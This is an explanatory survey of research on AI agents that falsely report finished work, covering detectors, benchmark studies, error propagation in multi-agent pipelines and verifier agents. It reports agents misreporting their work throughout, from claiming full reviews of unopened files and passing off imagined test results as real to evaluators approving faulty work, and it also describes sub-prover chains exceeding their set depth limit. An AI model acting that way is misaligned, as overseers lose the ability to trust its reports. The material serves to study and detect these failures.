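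On AppWorld, three judges read only the sequence of calls the agent had made, and the best score was 0.537. This does not show that the judges failed to recognise unfinished work. All 200 runs in the test had failed, half as false successes and half as honest failures, so a judge that correctly answered "no" to "did the agent complete its task?" every time, with equal confidence, would have scored exactly 0.5. Scores far below 0.5 do suggest a bias. Sonnet scored 0.274 with a checklist, which means it tended to rate runs that ended in a false claim as more likely to be complete than runs that ended in an admission of failure, although it could see no closing message in either. Advani attributes this to the volume of actions, with judges taking a long series of calls as a sign of work done. That explanation fits the hardest tasks, where false successes had the longer sequences, but not the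 easiest, where honest failures did.

### Counting words instead

Advani then trained three much simpler programs to tell false successes from true ones. The first counts the words and word pairs in a run, gives less weight to those that appear in most runs, and learns from labelled examples how strongly each indicates a false success. The second feeds the same counts to a set of decision trees, and the third is DeBERTa, a small neural language model. On tau2-bench tasks that were not in the training data, they scored 0.849, 0.825 and 0.827. The tree-based program takes about a millisecond per run, while a call to a judge takes four seconds.

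Some of this performance may be circular. The most useful phrases included "has been", "successfully" and "refund of", which the labelling patterns also match. A run had to contain such a phrase to be labelled a false success, but not to be labelled a true one. When Advani hid the 30 most useful phrases from the tree-based program, its score fell only from 0.940 to 0.939. A program that never saw the closing message still scored 0.924. These controls make a purely circular result unlikely. However, the first control used a random split of the data, with runs of the same task in both training and testing, so the program could have learned which tasks agents tend to fail. On unseen tasks, the tree-based program's score falls from 0.940 to 0.825.

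The programs also perform worse in a domain they weren't trained on. When trained on the airline domain and tested on the shop domain, or the reverse, they scored between 0.66 and 0.70. With 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain, the word-weighting program recovered to 0.827, but the tree-based one dropped to about chance. Somebody has to find those examples by checking the state, which is the work the program was meant to save.

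A company could use such a program to choose which runs a person should review. On the tau2-bench estimate, about 70 of every 1,000 claims of success would be false. If the program flagged the 100 most suspicious runs, it would catch about 50 of the 70, and the other 50 flags would be false alarms. Advani reports that the best judge, flagging the same proportion, finds only 13% of false successes but is right more often when it flags a run (58% against 50%). This comparison of precision is misleading because the figures imply that false successes made up nearly half of the judge's test set, against 7% for the program. At 7%, the judge's precision would be about 10%, so its 100 flags would catch around 10 of the 70.

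The 0.953 on AppWorld is much less useful than it looks, because the test included only the 1,879 failed runs. The program had to separate those with a status of "success" from those with a status of "fail", which an orchestrator could do perfectly by reading the status. An orchestrator can't tell from the status whether a "success" is true, and the test didn't measure whether the program can, because it included no true successes. Advani's rewriting test is also evidence against relying on wording. GPT-4o rewrote 50 honest failures as confident announcements, which made each a false success by definition, but the tree-based program flagged only 10. Advani recommends using such programs only to sort runs, and checking the environment directly when more is at stake.

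### Reports from real programming work

Benchmarks have known right answers, which real work often lacks. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) studies SWE-chat, a collection of conversations between developers and programming agents. The researchers sampled 500 sessions at random and took one work report from each where they could, which gave 435 reports. One author compared each report with the record of the agent's actions, and a second verified the result. They found that 162 reports (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, meaning one that the records contradict or that goes further than the records support. Of those 162 reports, 100 contained two or more such claims.

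With a sample of 435, the margin of error is about 4.5 percentage points, not counting any bias in who uploads their sessions. The developers in SWE-chat chose to publish their logs, and Yang and colleagues describe the figure as a finding about their sample, not an estimate for all coding agents. The figure also isn't a rate of false success, because a wrong file count or an unproven explanation of a bug makes a report unfaithful even if the work itself is fine.

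To find out what agents get wrong, Yang and colleagues used a different sample, made up of claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted were inaccurate or unsupported. Of the 339 claims they could classify, 235 (69.3%) overstated the success of the task. Most often, in 110 claims, the agent said it had done everything when some part was missing. In 71, it promised behaviour that the program did not show under some condition the task included, and in 56 it treated an intermediate result as proof that the whole thing worked. The remaining categories were misreported observations, evidence attributed to the wrong thing, and faulty technical explanations. Users are more likely to notice a feature that doesn't work than a wrong explanation, so 69.3% is probably too high for unfaithful claims in general, and it can't simply be applied to the 162 reports.

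In one session, an agent had to update a pull request, a proposed change to a shared project. It merged the changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". But it had pushed to the main repository, while the pull request tracked a contributor's separate copy, so the pull request hadn't changed. In another session, an agent reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy" based on a health check of the previous version. Both cases resemble the invented shop example, where a genuine test ran on the wrong copy. Rerunning the 225 tests or repeating the health check would not have exposed the problem.

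When a user challenged a claim, clearing it up took a median of three more messages from the user, and 5.6 minutes of recorded agent time. A pipeline has no user to object, so the next agent continues.

### How FaithDetector works

Yang and colleagues turned their categories into an automatic checker, FaithDetector, built on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It receives a report and the record of everything that happened before it. It picks out the claims that can be checked and compares each with the record, looking in turn for the types of error the study had found. It then returns a verdict of faithful or unfaithful, with the evidence and a reason. It doesn't see what the user wrote afterwards, because that would reveal the correct verdict.

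FaithDetector reached a macro-F1 of 93.06%, compared with 80.42% for GPT-6 Astra when it was given the same material and asked only, "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the faithful and unfaithful classes. The F1 score of a class is the harmonic mean of precision, the proportion of flagged items that are right, and recall, the proportion of relevant items found.

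The following counts are reconstructed from the published precision and recall figures. Of 2,356 claims, 484 were unfaithful, about one in five. FaithDetector caught 421 of them and raised 42 false alarms, while the simple question caught 289 and raised 78. FaithDetector correctly flagged a report of "infinite scroll" on a page that had a "Load more" button. One of its false alarms concerned a file that a standard installation command normally creates. The command had succeeded, but nobody had confirmed that the file existed.

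Both methods did far better than the judges on tau2-bench, but the tests differ. GPT-6 Astra is much newer than any of Advani's judges, and it could search the record. Its task was also easier, because a claim counted as unfaithful only if the available records contradicted it or did not fully support it, whereas tau2-bench compares the outcome with a hidden target. FaithDetector would not flag a report that agrees with incorrect records. Yang and colleagues caution that their annotations and the detector may share errors, and that the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of the categories. The simple question did not ask for a complete list, which may explain some of the claims it missed.

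### Complaints from developers and users

Yang and colleagues describe false reporting as a growing concern and cite *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which also collected the complaints that supplied Yang and colleagues' disputed claims. Tang and colleagues analysed 20,574 programming sessions, including those in SWE-chat, and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. The agent had misreported its own work in 22.58% of these episodes. The count excludes false reports that nobody noticed or that developers fixed without objecting.

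The evidence that inaccurate reporting has become more common is weaker than the citation suggests. Between February 2025 and April 2026, the share of episodes that involved inaccurate reporting rose, but the number of episodes per user message fell, so there may have been fewer false reports per message. The data also shifted towards command-line sessions, where developers delegate larger tasks and inaccurate reporting makes up 26.66% of episodes, compared with 20.36% in code editors. This shift would raise the overall share even if agents behaved as before. When Tang and colleagues analysed the two settings separately, the share rose in both, but neither rise was statistically significant. They speculate that training rewards working code and claims of completion more readily than honest reporting.

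Agents rarely corrected errors unprompted. Of the 1,504 episodes with a visible resolution, the agent corrected the error after the developer objected in 91.49% and on its own in 2.99%. The study only includes episodes in which a developer objected, so it will have missed some errors that agents noticed first.

For *Babysitting AI Agents* (October 2026), Mittal, Neville and colleagues used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts for accounts of agents mishandling a delegated task, and found 6,623 instances. In 679 of them (10.3%), the agent had reported actions it never took. One user discovered that an agent had left one of 15 files untouched after reporting otherwise. As in MAST, running on without progress was more common (15.4%) than premature termination (4.5%).

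Mittal and colleagues do not treat these shares as estimates of how common the failures are, because people post about whatever annoys them. They also surveyed 73 experienced users, who rated scenarios of each failure, with 14 to 17 ratings per type. The users considered misreported actions both serious and hard to notice. Premature termination averaged only 2.35 out of 5 for severity, but in their taxonomy it includes cases where the agent openly hands back unfinished work, which a user can see and deal with. An early stop combined with a false report is more dangerous, and a Reddit post can describe it only if the user eventually found out.

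### Current models and the developers' own measurements

Most of the runs on tau2-bench and AppWorld used models that have since been replaced. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested 12 newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, on tasks that required them to review a set of files, such as a security audit of a billing service. All the files fitted into the models' context windows, no tool was broken, and the instructions did not encourage cheating.

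The outcome is easier to establish here than in customer service. A program counted a file as read if the record of tool calls contained at least one line unique to that file. A language model then compared the agent's report with the program's list of unread files and decided whether the agent had admitted not reading them. The model did not have to work out which files the agent had read.

Agents left at least one file unopened in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%). In 409 of those 774 runs they explicitly claimed a complete review, in 213 they didn't mention the gap, and in 152 they disclosed it. If every agent that opened all the files also claimed a complete review, about 53% of such claims were false, by the same arithmetic used for tau2-bench. This figure reflects whether agents did the work they claimed, not whether their conclusions were right, so it isn't directly comparable with the 7%.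 Still, Smyth and colleagues planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed them about 1.8 times as often as agents that opened every file.

The models misled in different ways. Opus 5 never stayed silent about its coverage, but it explicitly claimed full coverage in 36 of its 61 incomplete runs. Grok-4.6 made such a claim in only 8 of 82 and stayed silent in 54. An orchestrator that looked only for explicit claims would rate Grok-4.6 as more honest, though it disclosed its gaps less often. In a separate experiment with six of the models, requiring agents to delegate to subagents increased how many files they covered, but most of the remaining incomplete reviews were still misleading.

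The developers have begun to measure false reports of success themselves. Smyth and colleagues report that Anthropic's 2026 system cards (the safety reports published with its models) score "false completion claims", and that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours seen in programming work. *Section 4a*, a summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports dramatic reductions in misleading claims about the model's own actions. Readers can't tell from a reduction relative to earlier models how many false claims remain. The developers also choose the tests, so their scores can't replace an outside measurement like the one by Smyth and colleagues.

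In a mixed assessment of its model Opus 5, Anthropic found "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. The company also acknowledges, in a passage that Smyth and colleagues quote, that Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". If a subagent falsely reports success, an orchestrator that does this repeats the false report as its own.

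## How one false report spreads through later steps

A false completion report does little harm until another step relies on it. In the shop example, the harm came when the orchestrator started the release. To see how this happens in real pipelines, researchers have to read failed runs step by step and decide where each went wrong. Much of the evidence comes from Who&When, a public collection of failed runs, and from a later study that reread about half of those runs.

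### The Who&When collection

For *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), Zhang, Yin and colleagues collected logs of 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. The systems were answering real-world questions from two benchmarks. An algorithm called CaptainAgent built 126 of them, each tailored to one question, and each supplied one run. The other 58 runs came from Magentic-One, a hand-built system whose orchestrator directs four agents: one browses the web, one reads files, one writes code and one runs commands.

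Three experts marked the "decisive error" in each log, meaning the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Reading the logs to judge this took them 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per log. Each was unsure about 15–30% of their first labels, and they settled those by discussion. Language models did much worse at the task. At best, they named the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases and the exact step in 14.2%. An orchestrator that detects a failed job would therefore usually be unable to identify which step to repeat.

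Because every run in the collection failed, it can show how failures develop but not how often a false report leads to one.

### From origin to symptom

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, analysed 95 failed runs: 59 from CaptainAgent teams, 29 from Magentic-One and 7 from the human-labelled MAST traces. A separate instance of Anthropic's model Claude read each run in full and filled in a 38-field record under a written protocol.

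The origin is the earliest error whose consequences reach the final failure. The symptom is the step where the system gives the failing output as its final answer, or where the run ends. Each reuse of the wrong information between the origin and the symptom counts as a hop. The median number of hops was five, with a range of two to eight. In the Who&When runs, the origin typically came 18% of the way through, and the symptom appeared a median of 5.5 steps later.

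Most often, an agent forms a false belief in its record of the task, such as its plan or list of facts. It sends the belief to another agent, and some agent acts on it. In 71 of the 95 runs, the error began in such a record. In 40 runs, an agent made a wrong decision despite having adequate information, and in 25 an agent made something up. For example, some agents gave a tool a placeholder such as "path_to_local_copy" instead of a real file location, and the tool reported success. The next agent then had a success message from the tool about a file that didn't exist.

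In 68 runs, the log contained evidence contradicting the error before the symptom appeared. Agents acted on that evidence in only 7 runs. In 41, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it but continued without acting on it. One verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

The only human check on Claude's labels is a comparison with the expert labels in Who&When. The origin Claude labelled matched the experts' decisive error in 40 of 88 runs, came earlier in 37 and later in 11. An earlier origin is expected, because the decisive step often acted on an assumption already in the plan. The number of hops also depends on what the annotator counts as a reuse, so five is best read as "several".

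Wang and colleagues also report that agents responded to trouble in 34 runs, usually by retrying or replanning, and that no response fully removed the wrong information. The study's design nearly guarantees this result, because the sample contains only failed runs and an error counts as the origin only if its consequences reached the failure. In most of the 11 runs with a later origin, the agents had repaired the error the experts marked and then failed for another reason. Agents do sometimes recover, but the study can't show how often.

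### A test result that was only an example

Wang and colleagues trace one MAST run in detail. HyperAgent was working on a bug in Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts, in which a slider blocked the user from operating other controls. HyperAgent's planner assigns work to a navigator, an editor and an executor, and the run took seven planner rounds.

After the code change, the executor wrote and ran a test script. The script opened an interactive chart window, and a person would have had to move the slider to learn anything. The only output was a routine message about fonts. The executor noted that someone needed to operate the chart by hand, but its report to the planner listed the steps of such a test, concluded that the issue "has been resolved", and ended with "The above output is just an example".

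The false belief entered at this handoff, when the planner received a real but irrelevant output and an imagined result in the same message. The planner thanked the executor for "running the test and providing the results", stated that the solution "has been tested", and ended the task. It had received the executor's caveat but left it out of its conclusion. Wang and colleagues don't say whether the code change worked. The documented falsehood is the claim that a test was completed, which a benchmark that checked only the final code would miss.

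A false belief can also stall a run. In a simulated company, a single agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", then sent a different colleague a message addressed to Alex. For its remaining 81 turns, it reported that it was waiting for Alex's reply. The directory listed two users with that name and the message header showed the wrong recipient, but the agent checked neither. Rewinding the agent's memory would not have restored the account's original name.

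### CaptainAgent and Magentic-One

The two main systems in the study failed in different ways.

| Share of failed runs, unless stated | CaptainAgent (59 runs) | Magentic-One (29 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Error began as a fabrication | 39% | 7% |
| Error began while the system was setting up the task | 20% | 0% |
| Log contained contradicting evidence | 64% | 90% |
| An agent or tool flagged a problem | 25% | 41% |
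| Median steps from origin to symptom | 5 | 18 |
| Harness supplied the final answer | 0% | 55% |

In some CaptainAgent runs, the manager garbled the user's question or replaced it with a different one when passing it to its team. A verifier on such a team could correctly approve an answer to the wrong question. It would need the user's original request to catch the error.

Magentic-One's orchestrator keeps a progress ledger, a running record in which it notes whether the agents are repeating themselves. The ledger helps explain why the system flagged problems more often, but its runs were also longer (a median of 33 steps against 9), which gave it more chances to do so. When the orchestrator detected a loop, it typically changed the next action but kept the assumption that had caused the loop. For example, if it wrongly assumes that a web page lists a museum's opening hours, it can send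 the browsing agent back with new search terms, and the agent will fail again because the hours aren't there.

The last row of the table has a different cause. The model provider's content filter rejected one of the orchestrator's requests, which crashed the run, and the experiment's script then printed a final answer that no agent had written. Wang and colleagues searched the text of all 184 logs and found this crash in 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs, 25 of which ended with such an answer. In those 25 runs, the false completion report came from the script, which failed open at the last step. The experts had blamed an agent other than the orchestrator in 21 of them. They may have identified real mistakes, but nobody can tell whether the agents would have recovered without the crash.

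### A forecast from thin evidence

Information can also seem stronger as it moves along a pipeline. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* compared five designs on 100 questions from a prediction market, where people bet on future events. All five used the same model and had no web search. The sequential pipeline had research, analysis and forecasting stages, each working from the previous stage's output.

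One question was whether the Bills, an American football team, would win a game by at least eight points. The market put the chance at 50.2%. The other four designs added no information and answered 50%. The pipeline answered 25%, and the Bills won by at least eight. The researchers, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, describe the earlier stages' analysis as "a polite gloss on no real evidence". They argue that once those stages had produced some analysis, the pipeline's structure kept the last stage from declining to commit.

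The structure didn't prevent an answer of 50%, so this is an interpretation of a single case. The departure from 50% would have been just as poorly supported if the Bills had lost. The Brier score, the usual penalty for a forecast, is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The pipeline scored 0.56 on this question, and the other designs scored 0.25. That difference is large enough to explain why the pipeline had the worst average of the five designs on the 17 sports questions.

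Over all 100 questions, the pipeline had the best average score, 0.153, against 0.159 to 0.181 for the other designs, though the differences were too small to be statistically reliable. On a question about the price of oil, it assigned a probability of 85% to an event that did happen, while the other designs assigned between 12% and 58%. A pipeline that builds on its first stage does well when that stage finds useful information, but the later stages need a way to detect when it hasn't.

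### Ten reports in a row

The chance of at least one false report grows quickly with the number of subtasks. If each "done" has a probability *p* of being false, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* is false is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each of ten subtasks has a 7% chance of a false report, the rate estimated earlier from customer-service runs, the chance of at least one false report is 1 − 0.93¹⁰, or about 52%. The 7% comes from single agents on one benchmark, so the calculation illustrates how the risk grows with the number of subtasks and doesn't predict how any particular pipeline will behave. A false report also doesn't always ruin the result, since a later step may not depend on it.

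*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives a formula in which a central checker that catches a share *d* of errors lowers the error rate from *p* to *p*(1 − *d*).

| Check on each of ten reports | Chance that at least one false report gets through |
|---|---|
| None | 52% |
| One check that catches half | 30% |
| Two independent checks that each catch half | 16% |
| One check that catches nine in ten | 7% |

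Ten reports are therefore as reliable as one unchecked report only if the checker catches about 90% of the false ones. The figure in the third row holds only if the two checks fail independently. If the second check reads the same message and misses the same errors as the first, the figure stays at 30%. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how often the second check misses errors that the first one missed, instead of its overall accuracy.

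Retries help less than one might expect. An orchestrator normally repeats a subtask after an accurate report of failure. If the new attempt has the same odds as the first, 7% of the eventual "done" messages are still false. The odds are probably worse, because subtasks that need a second attempt tend to be harder. Wang and colleagues cite figures for a programming agent whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% after a failed edit.

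Retries after a rejected report can undo the benefit of a check. Suppose a subagent repeats the same false report every time, and each check has an even chance of catching it. With unlimited attempts, the report eventually passes, and the chance that a false report gets through somewhere in the pipeline rises from 30% back to 52%, the same as with no checks. With a limit of three attempts, it is 47%. A retry helps only if the subagent corrects its mistake, which is harder when the rejection doesn't include a reason.

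Errors are also unlikely to be independent. If an expired password makes every save fail, all ten reports could be false. If the ten reports were always all true or all false, the chance of at least one false report would be only 7%, but when it happened the orchestrator would have ten false reports to deal with. If a run never contained more than one false report, the chance would be 70%. The expected number of false reports per run is 0.7 in both cases.

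An early error can also make later ones more likely, for example when a second agent relies on a file that the first agent failed to produce. This adds false reports to a run that already has one, but doesn't change the chance that a run has any. If the 7% already includes these later errors, the rate for a subtask with correct inputs is lower, and the chance that a run has at least one false report is below 52%.

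Wang and colleagues use a simple model to show how much correcting errors matters over a long run. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and an uncorrected error has a 5% chance of becoming an irreversible failure. Without correction, about 10% of runs avoid irreversible failure for 100 steps. If agents have a 25% chance of correcting an existing error at each step, about 60% do. These probabilities are invented, but the model suggests that a pipeline can tolerate a fair number of errors if it corrects them soon after they occur.

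### Does a central orchestrator contain errors?

An orchestrator that reads every report has a chance to stop a false one. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared a single agent with four ways of organising several agents. They ran 260 combinations of model, structure and benchmark, with the same tools and equal computing budgets.

In the independent structure, agents work separately and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them. In the decentralised structure, agents debate one another. In the centralised structure, an orchestrator assigns the work and cross-checks the results. The hybrid structure adds some direct exchange between subagents to the centralised one. The last column below is calculated from the average success rates.

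| Structure | Error amplification | Tasks solved | Failures relative to a single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| Independent | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |
| Decentralised | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 |
| Centralised | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |

Kim and colleagues define amplification as the extra work that coordination failures cause, which they estimate from the text in the execution traces. The figure of 17.2 for independent agents can't be a ratio of failure rates, because a single agent already failed 53.4% of the time. Kim and colleagues put that ratio at about 1.1 to 1.3, and the averages in their own table give an even narrower range for every structure except the independent one.

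The ranking still makes sense, because a structure that joins reports without comparing them has no step that could catch a false one, and it did worst on both measures. Central coordination also reduced some kinds of mistake. Centrally coordinated agents overlooked facts established earlier at a rate of 8.3%, compared with 15.8–25.2% for single agents. But when Kim and colleagues predicted success from all their measures together, error amplification had no statistically significant effect of its own (*p* = 0.66). They attribute the differences in performance mainly to coordination overhead.

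The effect of a centralised structure depends on the task. On financial analysis, where agents can research revenue and costs separately, the centralised structure solved 63.1% of tasks, compared with 34.9% for the single agent. On a Minecraft planning benchmark, where each step depends on the one before, it solved 28.2%, compared with 56.8% for the single agent. The orchestrator had split short jobs into needless subtasks, such as looking up a recipe or checking an inventory that every agent could already see. Each extra subtask used part of the fixed budget and produced another report for the orchestrator to trust or check.

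## Verifier agents that misjudge the work

Cross-checking helps only if the verifier judges the work correctly. Engineers at Anthropic have described how checks went wrong in pipelines they built to write software. Three researchers at Berkeley recorded every model call, including verifier calls, in a system that searches for mathematical proofs.

### Sessions that saw progress and stopped

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) deals with jobs too long for one context window, such as building a copy of claude.ai, the company's chat website. The harness runs the agent in a series of sessions, each starting with no memory of the earlier ones. Early sessions often tried to write the whole website at once and ran out of context with a feature half finished. Later in the project, a new session would "look around, see that progress had been made, and declare the job done"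 before it was finished.

These sessions found real, working code and a very short request, neither of which listed the features still missing. No false report had misled them.

The engineers therefore had the first session write such a list, which contained more than 200 features for the copy of claude.ai. Each entry describes something a user can do, such as starting a new chat, and includes the steps for testing it and a pass field initially set to false. Every later session reads the list and a progress log, picks one unfinished feature, builds it, and leaves a note for the next session. The prompt allows agents to change only the pass field and forbids them in strong terms to delete or edit tests. Anthropic stores the list in JSON because its models were less likely to overwrite a JSON file than a Markdown one. The format itself does not prevent destructive edits, according to an account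 of a talk on the method (AI Engineer, 2026).

A program can use the list to tell whether the project is finished by counting the entries still set to false. But the count is only as reliable as the entries, and Claude also tended to mark features as complete without testing them properly. It would run unit tests, which exercise one piece of code in isolation, or send the server a request with the command-line tool curl, and not notice that the feature didn't work end to end for a person using the website. For example, a server can create a new conversation correctly on request while the "New chat" button on the page does nothing.

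Anthropic then gave the agent Puppeteer, a tool that controls a web browser, and told it explicitly to test as a human user would. The company reports that performance improved dramatically because the agent could now find bugs that were not obvious from the code, but it gives no success rates. Claude couldn't see the browser's own alert windows, and features that relied on them tended to have more bugs.

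The agent that built a feature still set that feature's pass field. If it wrongly marked a feature as passing, the error would be hard to undo, because later sessions choose their work from the unfinished entries. Each session begins with a short test of the basics, such as sending a message and getting a reply, but this would probably miss a fault in one of 200 smaller features. Anthropic left open whether a separate testing agent would do better.

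### An evaluator that talked itself out of its findings

Rajasekaran (2026), in *Harness design for long-running application development*, took up that question at Anthropic four months later. He had found that agents confidently praised their own work even when a person would call it mediocre. His pipeline borrows from generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces output and a second tries to distinguish it from real data. A planner turns a request of one to four sentences into a full specification, a generator builds the program one feature at a time in stages called sprints, and an evaluator grades each sprint.

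The evaluator controls a browser with Playwright and clicks through the running program as a user would. It also tests the server and the state of the database. It then scores the sprint on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any score is below the threshold, the sprint fails and the generator receives detailed feedback. Unlike the verifier in the shop example, the evaluator examines the environment state.

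Even so, Anthropic reports that in early runs the evaluator identified genuine problems and would then "talk itself into deciding they weren't a big deal and approve the work anyway". This is incorrect verification in the strict sense, because the evaluator checked the work and found the right evidence but reached the wrong verdict. An orchestrator that received only the verdict would have no record of the fault, although the evaluator's log contained it. The evaluator also tested superficially and missed subtler bugs.

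Rajasekaran says that a separate evaluator is still a language model and inclined to be generous to the output of language models, but that making it sceptical is far easier than making a generator critical of its own work. To make his evaluator more sceptical, he read its logs, looked for verdicts he disagreed with and rewrote its instructions. It took several rounds before he found the grading reasonable. The method needs a person who has examined the same work, and it fits the evaluator to that person's judgement. He reports his impression that the grading improved, but doesn't report a fall in the rate of wrong approvals.

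He also had the two agents agree on what counted as done before the generator wrote any code. The generator proposed what it would build and how to verify it, the evaluator reviewed the proposal, and they exchanged files until they agreed on a "sprint contract". The contract for one sprint, which covered the level editor of a video game maker, had 27 criteria.

Specific criteria probably leave an evaluator less room to dismiss a fault as minor, but they don't help with anything both agents leave out of them. Suppose the shop's coding subagent and verifier had agreed in advance that a $100 basket must come to $90. The test in the scratch session would have met that criterion, because it didn't specify which copy of the code to test.

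### What the evaluator cost and what it caught

The March 2026 post describes two programs in detail. For one of them, a game maker, Rajasekaran gave the same one-sentence request to a single agent and to the full pipeline.

| Run | Time | Cost | What he found when he tried the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game maker, single agent (Opus 4.5) | 20 minutes | $9 | The characters appeared but did not respond to the controls |
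| Game maker, full pipeline (Opus 4.5) | 6 hours | $200 | The game was playable, with rough physics and a wall too high to jump |
| Music program, simplified pipeline (Opus 4.6) | About 4 hours | $124 | The core functions worked, but far below professional standard |

The single agent terminated prematurely, ending its run with the game's central feature broken. The program looked right when opened, and only someone who tried to play would have noticed the fault. The full pipeline cost about 22 times as much and produced a working game.

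The comparison can't show how much of the difference came from the evaluator. The pipeline also had a much more detailed specification to build from, because the planner had expanded the request into 16 features over ten sprints. Each setup was run only once, and the person who judged the results had also designed the pipeline. The evaluator still missed small layout problems and bugs in deeply nested features.

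The music program gives better evidence of what the evaluator contributed, because the evaluator's feedback names the faults. In the first round, it reported that several core functions were for display only. For example, users couldn't drag clips along the timeline, although the specification required it. In the second round, it found that the record button switched on and off without capturing any sound. A verifier that only looked at the page would have seen a button that seemed to work. The evaluator was less useful on musical taste because, as Anthropic points out, Claude can't hear.

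For this run, Rajasekaran had moved the evaluator from every sprint to the end of the build. Opus 4.6 could do more by itself than Opus 4.5, and on tasks it handled well alone the evaluator had become "unnecessary overhead". He recommends an evaluator when a task lies beyond what the current model does reliably. This is sensible advice about cost, but a team with a new kind of task has to check the results to learn whether the model does it reliably.

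Newer models had already mostly removed one cause of premature termination. Claude Sonnet 4.5 would wrap up tasks early as it neared its context limit, a habit that Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* calls "context anxiety". Engineers worked around this by restarting the agent with a clean context and a written handover. By Anthropic's account, Opus 4.5 largely lost the habit, so the new pipeline did without the restarts. In May 2026, VentureBeat described /goals, a Claude Code feature that formally separates task execution from task evaluation.

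### Three verifiers and an unsolved problem

An evaluator can't test a mathematical proof by running it, as it could a music program. A proof assistant, a program that checks formal proofs step by step, can confirm some results, but only if someone has translated the relevant mathematics into the program's language. For open problems, this has often not been done. The system in *VIVA LA VIDA* (Xu, Zheng and Han, 2026) therefore relied on language models to check its proofs.

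In the problem, Alice must get a message to Bob by exchanging bits with him while an adversary erases some of them. The quantity α* is the largest fraction of all the bits sent that the adversary can erase without preventing Bob from recovering the message. Earlier researchers had found a method that works when 3/5 of the bits are erased and proved that no method works when 2/3 are erased. The exact value of α* is still unknown.

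In each round, a prover agent attempts a proof. A coordinator checks only whether the prover presents the proof as complete and, if so, sends it to the verifiers. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro then review it in parallel, and the system accepts it only if all three approve. If a verifier fails for technical reasons, the program records "not approved".

Xu and colleagues ran the system three times, each time with a different one of these models as the prover. The runs took 187 hours and cost $5,694 in total. The provers made 37 attempts, 12 of which reached the verifiers. The published totals are enough to work out what each verifier did.

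| Verifier | Approved | Rejected on the mathematics | No usable verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 | 9 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 2 | 10 |

Eight of Claude's ten missing verdicts were replies the program could not read, and the other two were errors from the model provider's service. Xu and colleagues suspect a mismatch between the required format and Claude's long reasoning, but have not found the cause. The program stored all ten as non-approvals, and one non-approval blocks a proof, so the system could not have accepted even a correct proof in 10 of the 12 cases. The runs finished normally, and the operators saw what looked like unanimous rejections.

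The two rules together make the system very sensitive to technical faults, though each is reasonable alone. Counting a missing or unreadable verdict as a rejection prevents an unchecked proof from being accepted because a server was down, and requiring unanimity reduces the risk of an embarrassing wrong announcement. If each of three verifiers returned a readable verdict 90% of the time and always recognised a correct proof, unanimity would let through 0.9³, or about 73%, of correct proofs. At the rates in these runs, the figure would be 2 in 12, or about 17%.

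The fault did not change any result in these runs, because GPT-5.4 rejected all 12 attempts, which was enough to block them. There is no sign that the system rejected a valid proof, but it very probably would have rejected one and given the prover misleading feedback. The program is designed to return the verifiers' reasons to the prover, and in eight cases one of those reasons was "Claude returned no parsed output." A prover can't use that message to repair a proof and might discard a sound argument instead. Xu and colleagues suggest storing abstentions separately from rejections and raising an error whenever a verifier abstains.

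Gemini made the opposite mistake when it approved three proofs that α* equals 2/3, calling one "mathematically rigorous, complete". Since no method survives the loss of exactly 2/3, the claim could only mean that methods exist that survive losses arbitrarily close to 2/3. GPT-5.4 rejected all three proofs, but a pipeline with Gemini as its only verifier would have reported a solution each time.

Xu and colleagues conclude that disagreement between different models protected the system. But they acknowledge that no expert has judged the three contested proofs and that the study did not test having one model review each proof several times, so a second opinion from the same model might have worked as well. Gemini was also the prover for 10 of the 12 attempts, so it wrote at least one of the three proofs it approved. The protection could therefore have come from not letting a model grade its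 own work.

Another safeguard also failed without any sign in the output. A prover could start sub-provers, which could start their own, and the program was supposed to stop this at five levels. The limit held with GPT-5.4, but the chain reached 8 levels with Claude and 108 with Gemini.

### Rejected arguments that became lemmas

The system also kept a library of lemmas, smaller results that later provers could look up and reuse. After each attempt, an extractor agent read the proof and all its reviews, and picked out statements that the text both made and proved. It had strict instructions not to add or repair anything. A second agent decided which statements to store.

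The rule suits proofs but not reviews, because a reviewer often works out the consequences of a claim to show that it is wrong. One stored lemma solves p = 1/2 − p/6 and concludes that the cost is 3/7. The algebra is correct, but the equation may hold only under an assumption that the reviewer was attacking. A later prover that finds the lemma sees what looks like an established fact about the problem. Another entry gives a value of 4/9, "not 5/8", wording left over from the argument it came from.

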